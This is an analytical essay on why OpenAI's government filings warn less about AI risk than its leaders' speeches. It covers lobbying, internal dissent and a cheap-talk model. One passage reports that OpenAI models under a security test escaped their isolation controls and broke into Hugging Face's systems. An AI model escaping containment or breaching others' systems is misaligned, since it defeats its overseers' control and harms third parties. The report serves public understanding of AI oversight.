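The public letter shows that employees opposed their company's position, but the claim that the policy team had escaped control rests on one unnamed person. A year later, TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reported that a "prominent AI safety leader", also unnamed, had described a growing split between OpenAI's government affairs team and its research organisation. The two accounts agree, but readers cannot tell whether the speakers know different things or have heard the same stories.

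OpenAI says its opposition to SB 1047 began before Lehane officially took over policy. If so, he didn't turn a cautious policy team against regulation by himself, because under Makanju the team was already willing to fight a bill that some researchers liked. This somewhat supports the divided authority explanation, since it suggests the split came more from the departments' different jobs than from one combative newcomer. But Lehane may have influenced the team before he officially took over, since he had already been on the staff for months, and he was running policy by the time of the veto in late September.

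### Achiam and Wolfe object in public

Two later disputes also set OpenAI employees against the people who handle its politics and lawsuits. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, described how a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. Encode is a small non-profit that had supported SB 53, a later California AI safety law, and filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI wanted Calvin's communications with Musk, including any about SB 53. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

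Joshua Achiam was then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, leading a team that promoted the company's stated aim of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. Writing on X in a personal capacity, he said he was possibly risking his whole career and that "this doesn't seem great", as quoted in Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). He also partly defended OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* quotes him as saying "Elon is certainly out to get us" and reports his view that OpenAI had a legitimate reason to take part in AI regulation. Kwon called the subpoenas a routine step in litigation and said opposition to the restructuring raised questions about who was funding the groups.

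Achiam kept his job at first. By the end of that month OpenAI (2025) had posted an event on its forum with Achiam and Kwon as speakers. In early 2026, within four months of his criticism, the company disbanded his team, moved its seven employees elsewhere and gave him the title of chief futurist, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, covered the change on 12 February. In July he told colleagues that he was leaving after nearly nine years and did not point to one specific reason, according to a summary of WIRED's reporting, AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) counts his exit among a spate of departures from safety and alignment work, along with that of Johannes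 Heidecke, the head of safety systems. None of these reports connects the loss of his team or his departure to what he wrote about the subpoenas.

The other dispute was over how to talk about AI. In April 2026 Lehane told the San Francisco Standard that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. He described two extremes: people who expect a life of leisure in beachside homes, and "the doomers", who have "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity". *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* (Angelo, 2026) reported these remarks a week after a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home, so Lehane had reasons for concern besides the company's image. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI researcher, publicly objected to the remarks. Lehane didn't name anyone as a doomer, but Altman had signed a statement about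 the risk of extinction from AI, and an employee who took that statement seriously could reasonably wonder whether Altman or Lehane spoke for the company.

Outsiders have noticed the same unevenness. In *OpenAI #15*, the blogger thezvi reprinted a comment by Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, who called some of the company's safety work great but also criticised its "dishonesty & intimidation tactics". A company would look roughly like this from outside if different people were in charge of its research and its politics, or if one group of leaders wanted both the safety work and the tactics.

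### Dissent with permission

The main weakness of this evidence is that it shows only disagreement, and people can be free to oppose a decision without having a share in making it. Leaders with complete control over the filings could let researchers sign whatever they liked, especially if the signatures would not change the company's position and allowing them made it look open. When OpenAI employees made political donations that set them against their leaders, even Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, told Inc. (2026) that staff seemed to feel able to "criticize and even flatly oppose" what their leaders did.

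Kwon's part in the SB 1047 dispute further weakens the claim that authority was divided. He signed the company's letter against the bill and told employees that they could sign the letter for it. On its forum page of October 2025, OpenAI described him as overseeing policy, legal and social impact, which would put him above the team that fights bills and the lawyers who issue subpoenas. The description doesn't establish whether Lehane reported to him, but it does show that a senior executive who had known about the researchers' objections since 2024 was responsible for policy. Even the complaint that the policy team was "off leash" implies that someone could have controlled it.

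A defender of divided authority can answer that an executive may be formally responsible for something without paying attention to it. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy, as commander-in-chief, ordered the Navy to move its blockade closer to Cuba to give the Soviet leader more time to think. According to published accounts, the Navy obeyed under protest. But Allison inferred from the reported position of one boarding, 180 miles northeast of Nassau, that the destroyer involved must still have been on the original line, about 500 miles from Cuba, though he admitted that his reconstruction was partly speculative. If a president could miss that, a chief strategy officer could certainly miss a paragraph in a filing. This argument is good for the March 2025 filing, where nobody knows who read what, but weak for SB 1047, because Kwon himself took part in that public fight.

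### Three predictions

Many outcomes fit either explanation, so divided authority is worth believing only if it predicts things that two-track messaging doesn't. It makes at least three such predictions.

The size of the gap should depend on who wrote a document, regardless of its audience. If Global Affairs and Dean Ball's strategic futures team at OpenAI both wrote to the same agency about frontier models, their texts should differ on loss of control. Global Affairs should say about as little on the subject to voters as it does to the White House. If one team includes the warning for one audience and drops it for another, the division between departments can't be the reason.

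Filings should also change slowly, because drafters who start from the last document will repeat its omissions even after the chief executive has begun to say something different in public. The text should change much more when the company changes its drafters or reviewers than when a new administration takes office. If the same people were still writing the filings and the text changed sharply within weeks of an election, that would suggest somebody was adjusting the message on purpose.

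Finally, the gap between the speeches and the filings should shrink once somebody with authority over both has to compare them. That could happen if research leaders gain a say in sign-off, or if a legislator reads the chief executive's warnings aloud to the company's witness. The gap should already be small where a senior scientist works on policy, as Eric Horvitz does at Microsoft. If authority is divided, the leaders have overlooked the contradiction and should correct it in the next filing after someone shows it to them; if they leave it in, they can no longer say that nobody had noticed it.

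## The case that companies send two messages on purpose

The argument that companies send two messages on purpose starts from the fact that a chief executive who warns the public about AI can also find out what the company tells governments, and can change it. One filing that leaves out a danger might be an oversight. But if the omission lasts for years and outsiders complain about it, the chief executive has had many chances to correct it and has presumably decided to accept it.

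### What OpenAI's chief executive controls

In August 2024 OpenAI made Hannah Wong its first chief communications officer. According to Axios' *OpenAI names Hannah Wong as chief communications officer* (2024), she continued to report to Altman, and her job included "strategic messaging". Altman therefore supervised the person who ran OpenAI's public messaging, and he sat on the same executive team as Lehane, who ran its messaging to governments.

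Altman also does some of the government work himself. OpenAI had backed the executive order President Trump signed in June 2026, which set up voluntary cybersecurity checks of AI models for up to 30 days before release. According to the Revolving Door Project, OpenAI then confirmed that Altman would meet administration officials and lawmakers from both parties. He would almost certainly need to know roughly what his policy team wanted before those meetings.

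Altman has delivered the lighter message in person too. Fortune's *Sam Altman*, an archive of the magazine's stories about him, includes a headline from 8 May 2025 about him urging lawmakers against rules that could "slow down" the United States in its race with China. Eleven weeks later, at the Federal Reserve, he described his three "scary categories" of AI risk. Because he made both statements himself, a split between departments can't explain the difference between them.

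The two appearances are easier to reconcile than they seem, though. Altman feared that an adversary would get superintelligence first, which is a reason to oppose rules that slow down American companies. He also feared an AI that refuses to let people turn it off, and building superintelligence first would not prevent that.

### Ordering, knowing and failing to ask

A chief executive can be responsible for a gap in several ways. He might order it, by telling Global Affairs to leave out loss of control because the White House won't like it. He might learn of it from reading the draft or hearing a summary, and allow it. Or he might never ask what the filings contain. The filing could be identical in all these cases, but the evidence would differ. An order leaves emails or people who remember it, and a copy of the draft with his comments would prove that he knew, but failing to ask leaves almost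 no trace.

No OpenAI executive is publicly known to have ordered staff to send two different messages, but the difference would still be deliberate if executives knew about it and approved. A leader who merely fails to ask about it hasn't, at first, knowingly approved it. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in July 2026, according to Palazzolo in *OpenAI*, and no chief executive reads everything a company that size sends out. That excuse is weaker once someone has publicly described the difference, as a journalist did in June 2023, and a leader who still doesn't ask is probably avoiding the answer.

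A leader might accept the gap in order to suit the administration in office. Fear of legal liability is another possible motive.

### Brakel's criticism

Mark Brakel is policy director at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. In *The White House AI Action Plan*, a talk he gave to AI researchers shortly before the White House published the plan in July 2025, he accused the companies' lobbyists of distraction, exaggeration and undermining the states.

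Brakel's first example of distraction was a tax credit for training engineers in heating, ventilation and air conditioning for data centres, about which he said OpenAI had "made a lot of noise". He also cited the companies' enthusiasm for getting civil servants to use AI. He thought both subjects were important but hardly the most critical. His example of exaggeration was the claim that almost any government action would amount to surrender to China. He thought the campaign against state laws might matter most. Many of the companies' responses to the White House warned of a "fragmented regulatory environment", which he called code for the risk that states would pass bills like SB 1047. In podcasts, meanwhile, the companies talked about massive risks, and he asked them to bring "those two narratives a little closer together".

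OpenAI's March 2025 filing fits much of this description, but Brakel's examples vary in quality. The tax credit is a good example because it is so remote from the dangers that company leaders describe. The China example is weaker because it relies on *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published for anyone to read. A public essay can't show that companies save the China argument for officials. Brakel was open about his bias. He wanted a moratorium on AI that improves itself and a shutdown mechanism for every model, so nearly any company's filing would disappoint him. He did praise Anthropic's proposals for monitoring the labour market.

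Two of his remarks suggest something less deliberate than hypocrisy. He told the technical staff in his audience that they might not be fully aware of what their government relations colleagues did all day, which is close to the divided authority explanation. He also said the lobbying didn't surprise him, because companies act in their shareholders' interest, and a policy team could do that without anyone planning a second message. But the first remark was about technical staff, and a chief executive has far less excuse for not knowing what the government relations team does.

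### OpenAI in Washington and Brussels

The best-documented case is an older one involving OpenAI. On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI systems and have the authority to "take that license away". Five weeks later TIME published an article based on records it had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes a seven-page white paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft. The Act would put strict duties, including transparency and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems, and OpenAI didn't want its general-purpose models, such as GPT-3, to be classed as high-risk by default.

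In the white paper, OpenAI asked for less than TIME's headline might suggest. Its main request concerned a draft by the French government, which then held the presidency of the EU's Council. Under that draft, the provider of a general-purpose model could avoid the high-risk rules by forbidding high-risk uses in its instructions. It would lose this exemption if it had sufficient reason to think people might misuse the model anyway. OpenAI objected that the rule would encourage companies to "turn a blind eye" to misuse, since a company that never looked for misuse would have no reason to suspect it. It proposed instead that providers keep the exemption if they also periodically assessed possible misuse and took reasonable steps against it.

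A safety researcher could have made the same argument. The proposal would also have suited OpenAI, which described its existing safeguards as "industry-leading" and would have carried out the assessments itself.

OpenAI made three smaller requests. It wanted the EU to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text could be mistaken for human writing, and to rely on labelling rules instead. It wanted to make safety updates without a new official assessment each time, provided that it withdrew any update that proved harmful. It also wanted to exempt modest uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions, though it agreed that a system that decides who gets a job should count as high-risk.

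The European Parliament approved a text in June 2023 without the amendment on human-like writing. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights, who reviewed the white paper for TIME. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, complained that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted of its safety work, but refused when anyone proposed making that work the legal minimum. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that policymakers had requested the company's input and that the Act had since "evolved substantially". The company had supported a later compromise that created a separate category for "foundation models" with fewer duties.

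The white paper has weaknesses as evidence that OpenAI sent two messages on purpose. OpenAI sent it eight months before the Senate hearing, and before ChatGPT existed. The licences were for the most powerful systems, whereas the white paper concerned GPT-3, and someone could sincerely want strict rules for the most powerful systems and light ones for GPT-3. OpenAI's position was also not unusual, since Microsoft and Google had lobbied along similar lines. In October 2022 the US government told the EU that making every general-purpose provider meet the risk-management duties would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", as Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) records.

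Altman's own remarks are harder to explain as an accident. In London, in the same month as the Senate hearing, he told reporters that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the AI Act and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply. He soon withdrew the threat. But he evidently knew that his company objected to a detailed law that was close to passing in Europe while he was asking for one in Washington that nobody had drafted, so he had not simply failed to ask about its position on Europe. On 31 May, the day after his signature on the extinction statement became public, OpenAI met staff of Margrethe Vestager, a European commissioner, according to *Documents related to 31.05.2023 meeting with OpenAI* (Henning, 2023). However, Altman criticised the Act in front of reporters, which suggests that he wasn't trying to hide a second message from the public.

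The white paper names no author and is unsigned. Perrigo reported that three OpenAI employees had met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, but didn't name them. The Commission's register stamp, dated 11 May 2023, probably shows only when officials filed that copy. Altman (2023) gave a long account of OpenAI's safety practices under his own name in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*. It describes some of the same practices as the white paper, including customer monitoring and bans on harmful uses. OpenAI cited these practices in Brussels as a reason for exemption and in Washington as evidence that it was responsible.

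In 2023, before it hired Lehane, OpenAI was already calling for regulation in one capital and trying to soften it in another. This counts against blaming the gap between the two messages on people with his training. If anyone planned it, it was more likely leaders who were there throughout, especially Altman.

### A model of one speaker and two audiences

Economists have worked out when a speaker gains by telling two audiences different things. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyses claims that listeners can't verify and that have no direct effect on the speaker's payoff. In the model, only the speaker knows which of two states the world is in. Each of the two listeners chooses between two actions and wants the one that fits the true state. The speaker's payoff depends on what both listeners do.

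Suppose a company knows whether the risk from its next model is severe or mild. Safety researchers will join if they think the risk is severe, because their work will matter there, and go elsewhere if they think it is mild. Officials will write strict rules if they think the risk is severe and light rules if they think it is mild. Whatever the truth, the company wants the researchers to join and the officials to write light rules. The table shows the company's payoff, in invented numbers, from each audience when that audience believes the truth. The company gets zero from an audience that believes the opposite.

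| True risk | Researchers believe the truth | Officials believe the truth | Both believe the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Mild | −1 | +2 | +1 |

A company gains more by sending two messages if it can speak to each audience privately and each believes what it hears. When the risk is severe, the company gains 3 by telling researchers the truth and 0 by telling officials that the risk is mild. The total is 3, compared with 1 for telling everyone the truth. When the risk is mild, it gains 0 by telling researchers that the risk is severe and 2 by telling officials the truth. The total is 2, again compared with 1 for telling everyone the truth.

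If the company must make a single statement that both audiences hear, telling the truth about a severe risk earns it 3 − 2 = 1 and lying earns it 0. If the risk is mild, the truth earns it −1 + 2 = 1 and a lie again earns it 0. The company does best by being honest in both cases, although it would have lied to one audience or the other in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Honest public talk is possible when *v* + *w* is at least zero in both states, where *v* is the payoff from the researchers and *w* is the payoff from the officials when both audiences believe the truth. If strict rules reduced the company's payoff by 5 instead of 2, the sum for a severe risk would be 3 − 5 = −2, and the company would tell everyone that the risk was mild.

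Publicity can also make a company less honest. Suppose the company gained from being honest with researchers in both states, so they could trust what it told them privately. If officials were listening too, and strict rules were costly enough, the company would stop being honest with anyone. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and compare it to a referee who writes a less honest letter of recommendation because the candidate will read it.

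In the model, double talk isn't easy, even in private. Sensible listeners would realize that the company would tell them the same thing whatever the truth, and would ignore it. Two contradictory messages therefore work only on people who overlook the company's incentives.

Silence can work better than lying. If researchers would join by default and officials would write light rules by default, a company that reveals nothing earns 3 when the risk is severe and 2 when it is mild, the same as it would earn from two successful lies. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who won't tell two employees which of them will get a promotion, so that both stay. OpenAI's March 2025 filing is more like this than like a lie, since Lehane never denied that people could lose control of AI.

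People in a laboratory don't follow such models exactly, but Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found clear evidence that adding a second audience changed how speaker and listener communicated. A larger limitation is that the model has only one speaker, who decides everything. Under the divided authority explanation, no single speaker decides everything for a company. The model can therefore offer a motive for sending two messages but can't identify who acted on it.

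### Who reads the filings

A public filing can have only one audience in practice, so a company could use it to send a second message. An engineer weighing a job offer, for example, is unlikely to search through thousands of comments on a White House plan. If mutual discipline works, a filing is a poor place for a second message, because researchers and journalists can compare it with the company's speeches, but hardly anyone seems to do so.

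Private lobbying is even harder to follow. On 4 May 2023, Margarida da Silva asked the Commission for its records of meetings and correspondence with OpenAI. The Commission had 15 working days to answer and could extend that by another 15. In *Exchanges with OpenAI*, da Silva documents that officials repeatedly sent her the same apology for the delay and had still not released the records by 10 November. The files they eventually released included notes of meetings as far back as April 2022. Parliament had approved its version of the Act months before the release.

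This reply works better for researchers, who may never see a filing, than for officials, who can't easily miss a famous executive's warnings. Altman delivered his licensing proposal to senators in person. Officials who have heard that AI might cause extinction, and then read a filing about exports and power stations, may conclude that the filing is what the company really wants and that the speeches are publicity. One reader with a platform can also tell everyone else, as Perrigo did. But exposure may not hurt the company much if it comes after lawmakers have adopted some of its changes.

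### Inferring intent from results

Sceptics can fairly object that this argument infers intentions from results. No single filing that omits a warning given in a speech can show that somebody planned the difference, because a drafter who forgot the warning, ran out of space or disagreed with Altman would have produced the same filing.

Carelessness becomes a less convincing explanation as the omissions accumulate and all make the filings less alarming than the speeches. Careless drafters would sometimes make a filing more alarming. A consistent pattern rules out chance, but divided authority could still explain it, because a policy team that sees its job as winning lighter rules would lean the same way every time. How leaders respond when someone shows them the contradiction is better evidence of intent.

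OpenAI's June 2023 comment to the Commerce Department matched Altman's call for licensing, so the company's record doesn't clearly show a years-long gap between its filings and its leaders' public statements. Someone who thinks companies send two messages on purpose could reply that the Biden administration wanted to hear about accountability, so OpenAI had no reason to hold back. That may be right, but if both a gap and the lack of one can be taken as support for this explanation, it needs firmer tests.

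More recent examples involve the company's top leaders. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reported that in April 2026, after an attack on his home, Altman wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". That September, Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, contrasted Lehane's campaign for similar laws in several states with the fact that OpenAI's president was helping to fund Leading the Future, which was working to override such laws. Because senior leaders were involved on both sides, a lack of contact between junior staff can't explain the contradiction.

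Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, argues that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and character rather than the regulation of their companies. For a legislator deciding how to vote, she is largely right, because a request for weaker rules has the same effect whatever its author privately believes. Intent matters more to someone choosing a remedy, because giving research leaders a say in the filings might close an unintended gap between a company's two messages but would do little about one that the chief executive wanted.

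### What deliberate messaging predicts

If leaders knowingly approve two messages, the text should vary with the reader even when the writer stays the same. For example, Lehane or Altman would probably say more about loss of control to worried voters than to an uninterested White House. The documents compared need to come from the same month, because a writer's views might change over a year or two.

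If companies send two messages on purpose, the gap should also be widest where the other audience is least likely to look. Papers and meetings that a company expects to stay private should contain the least about severe risk, published filings somewhat more, and televised testimony the most. Divided authority would not explain this order when a single policy team prepares all three. The white paper and the Senate testimony fit the pattern, but they are only two documents, written eight months apart for different governments. More requests like da Silva's could test it properly.

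Finally, if the gap is deliberate, it should persist after someone points it out. Leaders who wanted the gap would defend it or move the milder message somewhere less visible. They would add the missing warning only once leaving it out began to hurt the company, for instance because researchers were turning down jobs or voters had begun to demand stricter rules.

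## The companies' own account: one position with technical input

The companies say that a filing gives the view of the whole company, with researchers supplying the technical knowledge and policy staff turning it into requests that officials can act on. By this account, a filing would read differently from a speech or a safety report even when everyone in the company agrees, so the gap does not reflect a failure of organisation or honesty.

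### How the companies say they form positions

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told Lapowsky, "We greatly value and rely on technical input in forming our policy positions." Bourgeois didn't say who gives this input, at what stage, or what happens when policy staff disagree with it. She credited Lehane with pushing to hire Aaron Chatterji, a former chief economist at the Commerce Department, as OpenAI's chief economist. That suggests Lehane wants experts around him, although Chatterji's expertise is in economics, not model safety.

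OpenAI's recruitment notice *Public Policy Manager, Global Affairs* (2026), posted in June, describes a Policy Development and Operations team within Global Affairs that leads work on the company's policy positions worldwide. The manager would analyse draft laws, consult the research, safety systems, legal and product teams, and set out the trade-offs and disagreements. The manager would also make sure that technical teams' "perspectives are reflected in our policy agenda and advocacy". Candidates should understand frontier risks, including alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

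OpenAI's job notice matches the companies' account well. It also makes someone who works for Global Affairs, and reports to its head of policy development, responsible for representing researchers. If a safety researcher's warning got lost along the way, the researcher might never find out. The notice describes what OpenAI wanted from a future employee, so it can't show how the company wrote its 2025 filings.

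In March 2026, Anthropic put three research teams into a new Anthropic Institute under Jack Clark. One tests the limits of Anthropic's models, another studies how people use them, and the third studies their economic effects. Sarah Heck took charge of a separate Public Policy team, whose subjects include model safety, export controls and energy. Anthropic said that what the Institute learns will inform how the whole company acts. Presumably that includes its policy filings, but the company didn't explain how findings get from Clark's researchers to Heck's staff, or who decides if they disagree.

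The closest thing to an account from Google and Microsoft comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members include both companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In its answer to the White House's February 2025 request, the Forum said that it draws on its members' technical expertise and focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and advanced cyber threats. A company could reasonably leave some of the explanation of severe risk to the Forum and use its own fifteen pages for other things. But Lehane didn't refer officials to the Forum's answer, and loss of control isn't one of the Forum's two main subjects.

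### What the government asked

Officials running a consultation ask different questions from interviewers. Altman described his fears at the Federal Reserve's conference because someone asked about them. If nobody asked Lehane about OpenAI's fears, comparing his statements with Altman's will exaggerate how much they differ.

This argument works best for OpenAI's October 2025 filing. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked which federal laws, regulations and procedures hinder AI. All six questions concerned such barriers or ways around them, and respondents were to cite the relevant part of the federal code where they could. A warning about superintelligence would have been a strange reply. However, OpenAI also went beyond the questions to ask for something it wanted, a national target for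 new power capacity.

The argument is weaker for the March 2025 filing, since the National Science Foundation's request left room for warnings about severe risk. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, responded to the same request by warning that people could misuse AI to cause a biological catastrophe. Giving such warnings is NTI's purpose, though, and it didn't need to save space for copyright.

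In OpenAI's defence, officials asked for "concrete AI policy actions" in the February request, so a respondent would naturally write about what the government should do and say little about why. The proposals in the March filing address risk more than its few words about weapons suggest. Lehane (2025) also proposed testing facilities on secure federal premises and technical standards for protecting frontier models from national security risks, perhaps under a redesigned AI Safety Institute. These measures would have been voluntary for the companies, and none expressly addressed models escaping human control.

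### The June 2026 agenda

The argument from form hardly applies to the policy agenda that OpenAI published on 3 June 2026, because the company chose the subjects and had no page limit. The agenda is a web page from Global Affairs, written for the general public, and its subjects range from teenagers' safety to electricity bills.

OpenAI (2026) put safety first among its priorities. It supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which emphasise public reporting on catastrophic risks, protection for whistleblowers and penalties for developers that fail in their duties. It also wanted Congress to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute. Under its proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models, develop a system of independent assessors and prioritise monitoring progress towards recursive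 self-improvement. Once that federal framework existed, federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

This goes well beyond the voluntary scheme of March 2025, though OpenAI still wanted relief from state laws in return. The agenda also comes closer to the danger that Lehane had left out. OpenAI suggested that policymakers start considering "model containment playbooks", which implies that a model might need containing. But the safety section doesn't explain why self-improvement is worth monitoring or mention that people could lose control of the result, so a legislator who hadn't already heard the argument wouldn't learn it there. OpenAI wrote that its list of priorities wasn't exhaustive, which is a fair reason for omitting a topic but a weaker one for not explaining a topic it included.

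### Filings beside safety publications

The company's safety publications are a better standard for judging a filing than a speech is, because they deal with the same models and staff write them with care. A speech is a poor standard, since the speaker may exaggerate or improvise.

On biological and similar weapons, the March 2025 filing does fairly well by this standard. Lehane mentioned them only in brackets, but this did not contradict the safety staff's view of the models that existed then. Sixteen days earlier, OpenAI had rated the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk "medium" in its *Deep research System Card* (2025), a safety report on a model that does long research tasks online. The scale was low, medium, high and critical, and medium was the highest rating at which the company allowed itself to release a model. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*,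 its rules for handling severe risks, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe biological or cyber risks.

They differed in what they expected next. OpenAI also warned in the framework that its systems would "soon have the capability to create meaningful risk of severe harm". Fortune (2025) reported in June that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, expected some successors of the company's o3 model to reach the high-risk level. OpenAI was particularly worried that such models would help people with little scientific training make known biological weapons. Lehane didn't give the timing, which a government writing a national plan would want to know, though he did include a forecast that models would keep overtaking people at one test after another.

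The system card also has a medium rating for "model autonomy", which has no counterpart in the filing. Comparing equivalent material therefore narrows the gap on weapons, but most of the gap on danger from the system itself remains.

On self-improvement, the June 2026 agenda should be compared with what OpenAI published that September. On 8 September, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported the company's statement that AI agents were doing three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers. Twenty days later, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company's safety staff wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) Global Affairs had asked the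 government in June to monitor progress, whereas the safety staff now wanted developers to have to meet a condition before they could continue training.

That is a real difference in strength, but the two texts are nearly four months apart, and the safety staff didn't specify whether a government or the company itself should impose the requirement. A closer comparison is with OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which Global Affairs published on 21 September. It opens with self-improvement and describes keeping people involved in it as a company goal. It also links to a recent essay by the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the safety staff linked to as well. The companies' account would predict that two departments would work from the same text within a week, but this doesn't prove that anyone consulted Pachocki, because the essay was public.

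OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper on cyber defence, provides better evidence of technical input. It describes how OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards during a security test, got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI used its investigation of the incident to argue for stricter safety and security requirements across the industry. Only technical staff could have supplied the findings. They embarrass OpenAI, but it could hardly have kept the incident secret because the victim was another company.

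### Citations in 2,664 comments

If researchers regularly contribute to companies' filings, one might expect those filings to contain plenty of evidence. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) measured how much evidence different groups cite in comments on US AI policy. They gathered 40 dockets from ten federal agencies. A docket is the public file an agency keeps for a proposed rule or a request for information. They kept only dockets to which the government had later responded with a document such as a report or guidance. Removing comments shorter than two pages, copies from mass campaigns and unreadable files left 2,664 of the original 13,698 comments.

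The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the citations, with separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. They checked its output against 101 comments they had annotated by hand. The model found 81 to 90 percent of the citations, depending on the citation type, and about four in five of those it extracted were correct. The researchers then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites.

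Longer comments contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues used a statistical model that compares comments of equal length and accounts for differences between dockets and between organisations. In the table, the expected number of citations for each other group is their estimate for a business comment of typical length multiplied by their ratio for that group.

| Commenter | Expected citations at typical length | Research articles cited, relative to businesses |
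|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 4.0 | 1 |
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.1 (not a significant difference) |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 | 3.4 |
| Universities | 9.6 | 8.2 |

Businesses cited less than every group except individuals, and most of their citations were to websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms and their trade associations divide the work, which would fit OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum.

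Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to favour their own evidence, as an earlier study had found in the food industry. About half of the business comments did cite something the business had produced, but no group differed reliably from another. Thirty-eight of the 779 commenters, only ten of them businesses, accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations. Of the research articles that businesses cited, 16 percent were their own, compared with 40 percent for universities, so the figures don't support the researchers' statement that businesses refer most often to their own research. However, 64 percent of businesses' citations of their own research were to preprints, papers that had not been through peer review.

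These results are only weak evidence against the companies' account. The 709 business comments come from firms in general, and the main results don't separate frontier developers from the rest. Citations are also a poor measure of internal advice. If a researcher persuades a drafter to delete a false claim, no citation records it. Citations also don't show who supplied the technical claims in Lehane's March filing, such as that the cost of using a given level of capability falls about tenfold every year, because Lehane gave no source for them.

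Lehane linked to three OpenAI documents, all stored in the Global Affairs folder of the company's website: the *Economic Blueprint*, a paper on students' use of ChatGPT and an announcement about the national laboratories. He didn't cite the system card from the previous month. It looks as if the team worked from its own files, as one would expect under the divided authority explanation, but a drafter who had talked to the safety staff every day might have chosen the same links.

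### What would confirm the account

The companies could settle much of this by naming the researchers who contributed to a filing and publishing the procedure for approving it, including who can stop a draft. It would be even better if they published a record of a filing that changed because a researcher objected.

None of the four companies appears to have published any of this. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which accompanied the June agenda, lists only "OpenAI" as its author. Anthropic came slightly closer in 2023, when the British government asked AI companies about their safety policies. *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, part of Anthropic's reply, lists six teams that work on safety and related risks and mentions that a member of the company's technical staff, a former British official, led its testing for the gravest threats. It doesn't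 name this person or indicate whether any of the teams helped write the reply.

In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026), OpenAI wrote that people should judge its policy views by what it says and does in public, but its claim about technical input concerns work that the public can't see. OpenAI has shown that it can describe such work in its *Preparedness Framework*, which explains that the company's leadership may approve or reject recommendations on safeguards and that a board committee oversees those decisions. A similar paragraph about filings would show outsiders whether "technical input" means correcting a figure or having a say in what the company asks for.

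## Whether safety staff can change a company's position

Outsiders almost never see a researcher argue with a lobbyist over a draft. In 2026, however, OpenAI employees objected to the company's support for an Illinois bill and its president's donations to a super PAC, both of which were already public. OpenAI withdrew part of its position on the bill within about a month, and its president quietly stopped giving. The two cases are some evidence of whether objections from technical staff can change what a frontier developer asks of government.

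### The liability shield in SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), SB 3444, would have exempted developers from liability for "critical harms" from their frontier models unless the developers caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. State senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill on 4 February 2026, and OpenAI's Global Affairs team testified for it in April. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The exemption covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million.

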